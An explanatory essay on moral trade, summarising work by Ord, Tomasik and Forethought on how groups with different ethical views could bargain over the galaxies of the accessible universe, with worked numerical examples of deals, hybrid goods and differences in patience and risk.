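# Trade between moral groups over a future with vast resources

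## What would moral groups be trading, and over what?

Moral trade is an exchange that each party thinks makes the world better, or better meets its obligations, by its own moral view. Usually the parties can trade only because they disagree about ethics. The simplest cases are small deals between friends, but the same reasoning applies to much larger ones. If a civilisation from Earth comes to control many galaxies, its members will differ about what to do with them. A moral group is a set of people who share a view of what makes the future good and who control some resources. Such groups could bargain over the galaxies instead of fighting for them.

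The standard example comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), which describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. She gives only about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that help the world's poor. He likes plenty of vegetarian dishes, but he finds eating meat a bit more convenient and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, which neither would have done without the other's promise. Either can end the deal at any time. By changing his diet, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor, which he thinks is well worth the small sacrifice. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals, at a modest cost.

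Moral trade differs from persuasion because nobody has to change their mind. Paul still thinks that animals don't count. If Victoria had persuaded him otherwise, he would have given up meat for her reasons and asked for nothing in return. Moral trade also differs from an alliance. A utilitarian and a Hindu who campaign together for vegetarianism already want the same result, so they have nothing to trade.

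Moral trade is possible because the parties have different moral views, whereas ordinary trade depends on differences in their needs, tastes or resources. Ord gives the example of two charity directors who exchange a car for a website redesign. Both may think the exchange makes the world better, but he doesn't count it as moral trade because they would have made the same swap if they had agreed about every question in ethics. He does count mixed cases, such as Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat, where one side gains morally and the other gains only money.

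### Measuring the gains

In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity to fight a gun control bill, and her coworker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that supports it. These gifts would roughly cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000 instead. Each would still rather their own $1,000 went to their side's charity, but both gain from the deal because they prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to a stalemate.

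The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal, which here is the stalemate. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In moral trade, each party judges whether it is better or worse off by its own moral view. The gains from trade are how much better each party does, by that view, with the deal than without it.

Ord draws this as a graph. Each available option is a point with two coordinates, which are how choiceworthy it is on the first party's view and on the second's. Both parties can gain from any option above and to the right of the disagreement point. At least one party will refuse any option below or to the left of it, however good the other thinks it is. The two coordinates can't be added together, because the moral views have no common unit, so it may not be meaningful to say that the total gain is large even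 when both parties gain a lot.

The gun deal can work even if the two sides aren't evenly matched. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each think their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then sees the stalemate as worth $500 to her cause, not zero, and she should still accept the deal as long as a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for gun rights. The same calculation applies to Christopher and his cause.

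Sometimes no option beats the disagreement point for both parties, and they can still create one. Take two people who would achieve more by working together on a single project, where each thinks that joining the other's project is slightly worse than working alone on their own. A coin toss to choose the project may look better than working apart to both of them. So may a side payment, in which the person whose project wins moves some donations to the other's favourite charity. (All of this supposes that the parties can trust each other, including about what each would have done without the deal.)

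### From charities to galaxies

The idea is fairly new. Ord proposed in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of the gun and abortion debates should take some of the money they spend opposing each other and give it to a cause that both support. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) quotes that proposal and applies the same thinking to the far future. Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering and has reservations about space colonisation, argues that groups with opposed values may do better to compromise than to fight for total control. He thinks the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave. Ord's 2015 article in the journal *Ethics* set out the general theory. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, connected trade to the question of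 how good the future could be. One of the essays, *Convergence and Compromise*, written with Fin Moorhouse, treats bargaining between moral views as a main route to a very good future.

Ord doubts that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade, which made cities and technology possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought expect that the gains could be enormous. Much of this disagreement comes from the different settings they consider. Ord had in mind donors and voters with small budgets and limited ways to check up on each other, while Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine parties with galaxies to divide and far better ways of making contracts.

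### How much there is to divide

The accessible universe is the set of galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could still reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls it the affectable universe and distinguishes it from the much larger observable universe, which includes many galaxies that nothing we send out will ever reach.

The limit comes from the accelerating expansion of space. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) defines the boundary as the greatest distance that something could cover if it left today at the speed of light. That distance is the speed of light divided by the factor by which space has stretched, summed over all future time. In the standard cosmological model, the stretching becomes roughly exponential in the distant future, so each later part of the journey adds less and the sum approaches a fixed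 value. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) points out that a traveller with infinite time still covers only a finite distance, measured in coordinates that expand along with space.

Slower travellers reach much less. Just getting beyond the Virgo cluster of galaxies takes a starting speed of over 1 percent of the speed of light, about a hundred times faster than the chemical rockets humanity has launched so far. Armstrong and Sandberg nonetheless argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation already spread across many stars would find it relatively simple to launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe.

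MacAskill puts the accessible universe at 20 billion galaxies and about 10²² stars. Other counts differ, mostly because they include different galaxies. Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* starts from an estimated 2 trillion visible galaxies, so the reachable 6 percent would be 120 billion. But in 2021, astronomers using data from the New Horizons probe lowered the estimate of visible galaxies to several hundred billion, and 6 percent of that is close to MacAskill's figure.

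These limits are also somewhat uncertain because they assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. If it changes, the boundary moves. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025) reviews recent measurements from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, and finds mild-to-moderate evidence that dark energy changes over time, though well short of enough to rule out the standard model.

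The exact number of galaxies hardly matters for bargaining. If ten billion people split 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get two. When resources are scarce, groups mostly argue about shares, because whatever one group gets, another has to do without. But with two galaxies each, many people would run out of things they want, for themselves or for the world, long before they ran out of stars. Forethought explains this by diminishing returns. Most self-interested wants lose urgency quickly as people get richer, while moral aims tend to lose it more slowly and in some cases not at all, so a very rich person would spend additional wealth on whichever aim loses urgency most slowly. The useful question is then what each group would do with its surplus, and whether another group would care about that surplus more.

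### Linear, satiable, bounded and unbounded views

Groups with linear views would not have a surplus, because on these views twice the resources, used well, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, the usual example, holds that the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a second galaxy full of happy people is worth as much as the first. By MacAskill's arithmetic, a total utilitarian who got an ideal society across the whole Milky Way, and nothing of value elsewhere, would have one 20-billionth of the value that was possible.

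A group with a satiable view can get almost all the value it can from a small part of the available resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose. They are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Someone who thinks this is about as good as things can get would have little use for a second galaxy, and would lose little by leaving nearly everything else to a group with a linear view.

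A moral view is bounded above if it puts a ceiling on value, and bounded below if it puts a floor on it. Total utilitarians believe a future can always be better, so their view is unbounded above. On a view that is bounded above, improvements eventually stop adding much, however large they are. Someone with such a view might think a million happy worlds are barely better than a thousand. On a view that is bounded below, a billion galaxies of misery would be hardly worse than one. If a view is unbounded below, then however bad a dystopia is, a large enough one, or one with terrible enough suffering, would be twice as bad.

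To put numbers on this, MacAskill uses gambles. Set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means a future in which things go exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of what might happen. The value of any future better than extinction is then the probability *p* at which a *p* chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as getting the future in question for certain. He and Moorhouse illustrate it with invented values for three utilitarian views:

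| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Someone with the unbounded view would prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of the best feasible future to a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which someone with either of the other two views would find absurd. Those two views differ on bad futures, and on the last view even a tiny risk of the worst future outweighs a great deal of good. Some moral views don't fit this scheme because they imply that certain pairs of futures can't be compared.

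A moral view can put a ceiling on value without being satiable. The ceiling might be so high that the whole accessible universe gets nowhere near it, which makes the view linear for all practical purposes. The view is also effectively linear if the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, including alien civilisations. Whatever people from Earth do would move that total only a tiny way along the curve, and a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight. A view is satiable only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference that our own civilisation makes. Awkwardly, as MacAskill acknowledges, such views can favour one option over another even when the other is at least as likely to reach any given level of overall value, and more likely to reach some levels.

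### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it achieves at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly-great if it achieves at least 50 percent. They claim that on most plausible moral views, even mostly-great futures are a narrow target that a civilisation is unlikely to hit unless people deliberately aim at it.

Part of the argument is that a single mistake could lose most of the future's value. A rich, free and contented civilisation might still treat digital minds as property, for example. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. Filling the galaxies with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves, but spending the resources on lives full of striving and achievement would be a great waste if only the quality of experience counts.

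One toy model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. Three out of four futures are worth less than 0.034, under a tenth of the value at the 99.9th percentile. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A civilisation careful enough to get digital minds right would probably get some of the other questions right too, which would make good futures less rare than they are in the model.

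For linear views, the target is narrow. People would have to use most of the accessible universe, and use it for something close to the best purpose, because the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better per unit than nearly all the others.

For views with a low ceiling, the answer depends on how goods and bads combine. Suppose a civilisation produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and let *v* be the bounded function that turns amounts into value. We could net the amounts first, which gives *v*(9), or value them separately, which gives *v*(10) + *v*(−1). Now suppose a civilisation spans all 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²², about one star system, to something bad. If one good star system gets halfway to the ceiling, and the view treats goods and bads symmetrically, then one bad system gets halfway to the floor. If goods and bads are valued separately, the future loses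 half its value and no longer counts as mostly-great.

The netting method avoids this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it probably makes a good future easy to reach, but they think it implausible for other reasons. If goods and bads balance exactly across millions of galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would lift the whole from no better than extinction to near-best. That is a fair objection, but the separate method is hardly more plausible. Most people would not believe that one bad star system in 10²² destroys half the future's value, and they could reasonably take that result as evidence against the method rather than evidence that the target is narrow. The claim that the target is narrow is strongest for linear views.

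If the target were wide, compromise would add little, since almost any decent future would satisfy nearly everyone. If it is narrow, one of the two main ways to hit it is for most people with power to converge on the correct moral view and act on it, which would leave them little to bargain about. Forethought thinks such convergence is unlikely. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal, and that agreement should weaken once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it values for its own sake. Even two convinced utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If the target is narrow, this disagreement is enough for each to regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

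The remaining option is compromise, in which some people reach the right view, or each group reaches its own, and they trade with the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow, though only under the right conditions.

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1 percent of what it might be. Forethought reports that some of the arguments about convergence and trade later moved his estimate close to 10 percent, and that further analysis lowered it a little, to between 5 and 10 percent. These figures are his own judgements, not the output of a model. They are also averages, so an expected value of 10 percent could describe either a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future with almost nothing otherwise, or a guaranteed future that is a tenth as good as it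 could have been.

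## How could a small group get most of what it values?

Forethought's main example of a bargain over the galaxies has two groups. Most people hold fairly common-sense moral views, so a common-sense utopia gives them most of the value they think possible. A minority are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the minority takes all the other accessible galaxies and uses them to produce as much wellbeing as it can. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own view.

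The split suits both groups, even though the minority gets all but one of 20 billion galaxies. The majority had little use for more than one galaxy, and the minority gives up only one 20-billionth of what it could have had. MacAskill's Forethought summary of the argument, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, has a version in which one group asks for even less. Environmentalists who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems keep the Earth, and utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies.

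The idea of setting aside the Milky Way predates the idea of trading for it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Humans would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggested preserving a small part of the universe, say the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years, and turning the rest into hedonium. He was inclined to prefer this, and thought someone could prefer it and still give morality great weight.

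The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagreed. Whoever chooses between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way changes only what happens in the Milky Way, so the other galaxies shouldn't affect how we judge the choice. Inside the Milky Way, the choice might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suspected that pointing to the small fraction lost is no better than excusing a murder because 7 billion other people are still alive. (He also admitted that he shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve.)

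If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, this is a strong objection to someone who already controls everything and gives a galaxy away. But a utilitarian minority that starts with 1 percent of the galaxies gives up its claim on the Milky Way in exchange for the other galaxies. Whether it gets them depends on its choice, so by its own view it should take the deal.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point that doesn't depend on location. They discuss "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, and consider giving these minds 99.99 percent of everything and humans 0.01 percent. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the minds everything. For ordinary humans, it may be over 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy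 many orders of magnitude richer than today's. If the resources were 20 billion galaxies, humans would get two million of them, far more than the Milky Way alone.

Some ways of dividing the universe score very well on both views. It's less clear how a small group would reach one, because the people who hold 99 percent of everything would have to agree to give up most of it.

### Buying most of one kind of thing

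Moorhouse and MacAskill answer with the example of a coin collector. A multi-millionaire badly wants to own every known Roman coin that has a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can't get all of them, because museums keep some and a few private owners are too attached to theirs to sell. But he may well get most of them, even though he controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the owners who sell would rather have his money than their coins.

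The collector owns only a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he succeeds partly because the coins are cheap compared with his fortune. Distant galaxies could also be cheap, even though they contain nearly all the matter and energy that anyone could ever use. If nearly everyone would swap a distant galaxy for a slightly better place close to home, then all the distant galaxies together could cost less than a small piece of the Milky Way. A group with little wealth could then afford them.

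Forethought mostly imagines that the bargaining happens before widespread space settlement, so the parties would trade options, futures and other contracts on resources that nobody has reached yet. Over cosmic distances, importing a good might cost more than making it locally, but swapping claims doesn't require shipping anything between galaxies.

Tomasik says a deal made at that stage could take two forms. The factions could each get different regions to expand into, or they could agree on one compromise payload and spread it evenly everywhere. He likes the even spread because it would stop anyone from cheating by colonising more than their share. But the Milky Way deal has to take the first form, because an even spread would put a little of what each group wants in every galaxy and lose whatever the groups could have gained from caring about different places.

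### Which differences create gains

Some reasons people trade today might fade. Investors often trade because they disagree about what will happen, and Forethought expects them to disagree less once they all get advice from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). But better forecasts wouldn't make people want the same things. Forethought lists several differences that could still lead to trade in a civilisation with fully developed technology.

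Groups might value different kinds of resources. Some might want star systems with rocky planets to live on in the habitable zone, where temperatures allow liquid water. Others might want to preserve particularly beautiful parts of the cosmos. A group that only wants energy to run computers has no special need for either, so it could trade a habitable planet or a beautiful nebula for a bright but otherwise unremarkable star and consider itself better off.

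Groups might also value different locations. Some people care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, and others don't mind where things happen. The Milky Way deal relies mostly on this difference. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who needs only their own "neck of the woods" to be as they like it, and who expects other people's values to guide almost all of the future. He thinks this kind of view may be harder to maintain than it first looks, but not hopeless.

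The person he describes also wants the rest of the future to avoid anything morally repugnant. Someone can be indifferent to how many happy beings live in Andromeda and still care a lot about whether anyone tortures them there. The majority might therefore trade away its distant galaxies only on the condition that nobody uses them for certain purposes. The utilitarians would accept a ban on torture without asking for anything in return, since they want one too, but a ban on creating digital minds would rule out most of what they wanted the galaxies for.

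Groups can also differ in patience. Someone with a pure time preference values a benefit less simply because it comes later. Forethought suggests that some groups might want tradeable goods soon, for example to help people alive now, while others might not care when they get them.

At cosmic distances, even a very slight time preference has enormous effects. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so nobody could start using it for at least 2.5 million years. Suppose a group discounts the future by a thousandth of 1 percent a year. A benefit a century from now would lose only 0.1 percent of its value, but over 2.5 million years the discount would compound to a factor of about 70 billion. A trillion stars at that distance would be worth about as much to the group as 14 stars today, so another group with no time preference could get all of them by offering 15 stars today.

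*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models how patient and impatient private funders pay for public goods, which benefit everyone who cares about them no matter who pays. Earlier models assumed that all funders discount the future at the same rate, and Trammell finds that dropping this assumption changes the results substantially. In the simplest cases, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. Trammell also finds that, in a variety of circumstances, the patient funders invest everything they have for a long time before spending any of it.

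Trammell's funders divide up the timeline without a contract, just by responding to what the others do, and the less patient ones have a first-mover advantage. People in experiments also seem to find this kind of arrangement. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had players with different discount rates play repeated coordination games, in which players do well only if their choices fit together. Even small differences in patience made failures to coordinate significantly less common, because they gave the players an obvious order in which the more impatient player gets the higher payoffs first. When the differences were large, the players often traded across time, so that the impatient player did better for an initial phase and the patient one did better from then on. These experiments are only weak evidence about how whole civilisations would behave,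 but they suggest that people can spot and carry out this kind of trade.

A patient group could also increase its share of resources without trading, by saving more than everyone else and letting its wealth grow. Forethought points out that this may take too long if people make major, lasting decisions about the future early. Trade could be much faster because the group can immediately buy claims on the far future with what it already owns.

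The last difference on Forethought's list is in attitudes to risk, which matter when no amount of knowledge can remove the risk. Even a very advanced civilisation might be unable to find out whether aliens will have settled a distant galaxy before its own probes arrive. In an invented case, a cautious group needs one galaxy and has no use for a second. It holds claims on three, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being occupied, so it has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one. If a group with a linear view offers one safe galaxy for all three claims, the cautious group should accept, because its chance rises to 100 percent. The other group gives up one galaxy and gets 1.5 on average. A group's attitude to risk often follows from its view about value in this way, because a group that wants only a little mainly wants to be sure of getting it, while a group with a linear view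 cares only about the average.

Besides swapping resources, one group can pay another to change how it uses its own galaxies. In Forethought's example, most people might care little about the welfare of digital minds, but the minority who do care could pay them to treat these minds better if doing so took few resources. If decent treatment cost the majority 0.1 percent of its resources, a minority with 1 percent of everything could cover this with about a tenth of what it owns, and it would improve the lives of nearly all digital minds. If decent treatment cost 5 percent, the minority couldn't pay for it even with everything it had.

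Groups that seem to want opposite things can also reach a deal if each can give up things it cares less about. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats have to go. The ecologists care more about species diversity than about the number of animals, and more about big, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and add lifelike robots that can't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as a complete victory, so each side would get about 60 percent of what it wants. If they fought for total control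 with even odds of winning, each would get 50 percent on average.

A group gains more from trade if it can offer things that others value highly and it values little, or if it asks for things that others value little. Forethought adds that the group's final position also depends on its bargaining power, what it controls at the start, and trades between other groups.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they make it easier to see when a small group can buy almost everything it wants. Suppose that the majority holds 99 percent of everything, including 99 percent of the Milky Way and 99 percent of the other galaxies. The minority holds 1 percent of each. The majority puts 0.999 of its value on the Milky Way and 0.001 on the rest, so its score is

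0.999 × (its share of the Milky Way) + 0.001 × (its share of the rest).

Each of the two groups scores the outcome from 0 to 1 by its own values. The minority values all galaxies equally, and the Milky Way is only one of 20 billion, so the minority's score is almost exactly its share of the other galaxies.

Without a deal, the majority scores 0.99 and the minority scores 0.01. Suppose the majority trades all its distant galaxies for the minority's 1 percent of the Milky Way. The majority gains 0.01 × 0.999, or 0.00999, and loses 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00099. The gain is about ten times the loss, and the majority's score rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The minority gives up a hundredth of one galaxy and receives 19.8 billion galaxies, which raises its score from 0.01 to almost 1.

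The majority gains far less, only 0.009, but it started at 0.99 and could have gained at most 0.01. The deal therefore gives it nine-tenths of the possible improvement.

This would also happen in an open market where many members of each group trade freely. The minority's 1 percent of the Milky Way would trade for the majority's 99 percent of the other galaxies, because that is all each group has to offer. The majority's members would have traded up to ten times as much if they had it. If the majority negotiated as a single bloc, it might get the same share of the Milky Way for far fewer galaxies. Other rules for dividing the gains would give other results.

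Suppose the majority puts 0.05 of its value on distant galaxies instead of 0.001. It would then refuse the same swap, even though most people would still describe it as caring overwhelmingly about the Milky Way. It would gain 0.0095 and lose 0.0495, so its score would fall from 0.99 to 0.95.

The majority will still sell some of its distant galaxies. It values the minority's slice of the Milky Way at 0.0095, the same as 19 percent of the distant galaxies (0.05 × 0.19), so the market price is 19 to 1. At any lower price, members of the majority would outbid each other for the slice until the price reached 19. The minority sells its 1 percent of the Milky Way for 19 percent of the distant galaxies and, with the 1 percent it already had, ends up with about 20 percent of them.

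That is twenty times what it started with. But the minority has a linear view, so it gets only about a fifth of the value it thinks possible, well short of the half that would make the future mostly-great. Harder bargaining wouldn't help, because the majority's score is still exactly 0.99 and the minority already gets all the gains. Giving the minority more would leave the majority worse off than with no deal.

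The same calculation works for other values:

| Value the majority puts on the other galaxies | Market price of 1% of the Milky Way | Minority's final share of the other galaxies | Majority's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% of the rest | 100% | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 99% of the rest | 100% | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 49% of the rest | 50% | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19% of the rest | 20% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9% of the rest | 10% | 0.99 |
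| 0.5 | 1% of the rest | 2% | 0.99 |

The minority's final share of the distant galaxies is its starting share of all wealth divided by the fraction of its value that the majority places on those galaxies, up to a maximum of 100 percent. For example, if the majority places 5 percent of its value on the distant galaxies, they make up 5 percent of the market value of everything, so a minority with 1 percent of all wealth can buy a fifth of them.

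Very small groups would find it harder to get most of what they value. Forethought is interested in minorities as small as one person in a million. If such a group held a millionth of everything, it could buy all the distant galaxies only if the majority put no more than a millionth of its value on them. If the majority put 0.001 of its value on them, which was easily low enough for the 1 percent minority, the tiny group would get only a thousandth of the galaxies. That is a thousand times its original share, but still almost nothing by the group's own standards.

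### What the minority needs

The minority must have something to offer that the majority wants. In the example, this is its 1 percent of the Milky Way. If it owned only distant galaxies, it could offer only more of what the majority hardly values. Instead of local land, it could sell goods that impatient people want soon or safe claims that cautious people want, or it could agree not to do something the majority finds offensive. Its ownership must also be secure. A majority that can take the minority's slice of the Milky Way has no reason to pay for it, and the distant galaxies are worth buying only if nobody can take them back later.

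The majority must also care very little about the distant galaxies. As the table shows, the minority can get everything only if the fraction of the majority's value that depends on those galaxies is no larger than the minority's share of the wealth. Forethought's example more or less assumes this, because its majority sees a common-sense utopia as already close to the best possible future. The assumption is reasonable for people whose wants are satiable, since the Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars.

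The example also assumes that the majority values all the distant galaxies equally, so it loses the same amount of value with each one it trades away. This assumption makes things harder for the minority. Suppose instead that the whole 0.05 comes from wanting to leave the most beautiful 1 percent of those galaxies untouched. The majority could keep those, trade the other 98 percent that it owns for the minority's slice of the Milky Way, and score 1. The minority would then have 99 percent of the distant galaxies, compared with a fifth when the majority values them all equally.

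The majority's priorities could also change before the bargaining starts. Forethought notes that if people bargained now, many in the majority might get most of what they want from goods that they would soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may still want things whose value to them doesn't fall as they get more. Some might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or build more galaxy-sized art than a rival, so they would put a high price on every galaxy. If they put half their value on distant galaxies, a minority with 1 percent of the wealth would end up with 2 percent of those galaxies.

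## Which combinations of values leave little to gain?

The minority in the Milky Way deal does well because the majority hardly wants the distant galaxies. Suppose instead that both groups have linear views and care equally about every galaxy. One group has 99 percent of the galaxies and the other has 1 percent. Each wants to fill its galaxies with one kind of mind and thinks the other group's kind is worthless, so each group's score is its share of the galaxies. Since the shares add up to 1, one group can gain only if the other loses, and trade can't raise the minority's score above 0.01.

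Forethought considers mutual gains especially unlikely when most people's views are linear in resources and don't discount the future. People with such views don't mind where a galaxy is or how long they wait for it, and they judge a risky claim on resources only by its average payoff. This removes most of the differences that make trade worthwhile.

Linear groups can still trade if they need different materials. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants flourishing minds. The paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon for steel, while the other faction needs stars to power its simulations, so both gain by swapping planets for stars. These gains would shrink if better technology let each faction meet its needs with whatever matter and energy it had.

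### Hybrid goods

Linear groups that want exactly the same resources can gain if they find a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores highly on two or more views. In Forethought's example, hedonists might care only about bliss, while another group might care mainly about wisdom. Each group would see little value in people who had only the quality the other cares about, but they might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

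Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a similar case in which two people control a galaxy each. One wants to create a society where everyone is perfectly free, and the other wants one where everyone feels as much pleasure as possible. Each can adjust their own society a little for the other's sake. If each gives up 5 percent of what they want in their own galaxy and thereby provides 60 percent of what the other wants there, each gets the equivalent of 1.55 galaxies instead of 1.

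A hybrid is only worth making if it beats dividing the resources. Suppose that a mind that is both blissful and wise takes twice as much hardware as a mind that is only one or the other. A galaxy of these minds scores 0.5 on each view, where 1 is the score of a galaxy devoted to that view alone, and two equal groups would do just as well by taking half the galaxies each. If bliss and wisdom can share most of the hardware, so that the combined mind takes only 20 percent more, both groups rise from 0.5 to 0.83. In general, a hybrid beats dividing the resources only if its scores on the two views add up to more than 1.

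A small group needs a far better hybrid than that. In the earlier example, where the groups have 99 percent and 1 percent of the galaxies, the majority will accept any mixture of its own ideal minds and hybrid minds that keeps its score at 0.99 or higher. If the hybrid scores 0.9 on the majority's view, the majority loses a tenth of a galaxy's value for each galaxy of hybrid minds, so it will accept them in at most 10 percent of all galaxies. The table shows the best the minority could do with hybrids of different quality if it gave up its separate projects and got all the gains.

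| Hybrid's score on each view | Largest share of galaxies the majority would give to the hybrid | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 |

Even if both sides rate a hybrid use of resources at 0.9, the minority gets only 9 percent of what it thinks possible. It gets most of what it wants only if the majority thinks the hybrid is almost perfect.

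Equal groups have less room to gain. Two groups with half the galaxies each start at 0.5, so even a perfect hybrid can only double their scores. Forethought makes this point with a trade in which each party achieves 99.999 percent of the possible value in both galaxies, and the gain is still only twofold. A hundred equal groups start at 0.01 each, which leaves room for a hundredfold gain, but they would need a good that is nearly optimal on a hundred different views. Forethought doubts that one would exist in most cases. (The limit is less strict if all the groups also care a little about some further thing, because they can then pay for it together.)

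Good hybrids may be rare even for two views. On a linear view, the best future repeats the arrangement of matter that produces the most value for the resources it uses. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that this could be anything from a planet that lasts for an epoch to a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If the best arrangements are far better than nearly all the others, a good hybrid has to come close to the best on both views, even though they disagree about what the best is. People whose views have a low ceiling on value can make up for inefficient use by using more galaxies, but people with linear views can't.

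The evidence that a few arrangements are so much better is suggestive at most. In one preliminary survey that Forethought cites, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's ratings of their own memories don't tell us much about minds that nobody has built. Forethought adds that someone who is unsure whether a few arrangements are vastly better should still expect much of the value to come from the cases where they are.

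People with similar views can have less to trade than people with very different ones. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is important, but they worship different gods. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so they can't create a hybrid that satisfies both. But Annie and Claudia could share a planet where pilgrims worship Annie's god in an unspoiled forest.

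This example depends on Annie seeing no value in Bob's worship. If she thought it was half as good as her own, she would already score 0.75 when each of them had half the galaxies, and could raise that score by at most a third. She would still have little to trade for, but only because she already had most of what she wanted.

### Objecting to what others do in their own galaxies

So far, we have assumed that each group considers the other's galaxies worthless at worst. But Annie might think that Bob is committing idolatry and that every temple he builds makes the universe worse. Dividing the galaxies wouldn't settle this, because she would still object to what happens in his half.

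If Annie's side had enough votes, it could simply ban Bob's temples. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to most rich countries' bans on distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly, most people don't, and which are arguably not very harmful to society. The majority gives up almost nothing by voting for a ban, so the ban can pass even if most of its supporters barely care. They would have to care more if they had to compensate the minority.

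Giving every group complete control of its own territory can also go badly, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 with what became known as the liberal paradox. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If each person decides only what he himself reads, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, even though both would rather Prude read it and Lewd didn't. Sen proved that no rule for making social choices can, for every possible set of preferences, both give at least two people the final say over some private matter and always follow a preference that everyone shares.

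The twofold limit on gains from trade assumes that each group finds the other's galaxies merely worthless, so it doesn't apply when each finds them bad. Suppose two groups have half the galaxies each, and each values a galaxy at 1 if it uses the galaxy itself and at −1.5 if the other group does. If they leave each other alone, the average value per galaxy is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 for each group, which both consider worse than an empty universe. Now suppose each group could give up the practice the other objects to and lose only 10 percent of the value of its own galaxies. If both do so, and neither then minds what the other does, the average rises to 0.45 for each group.

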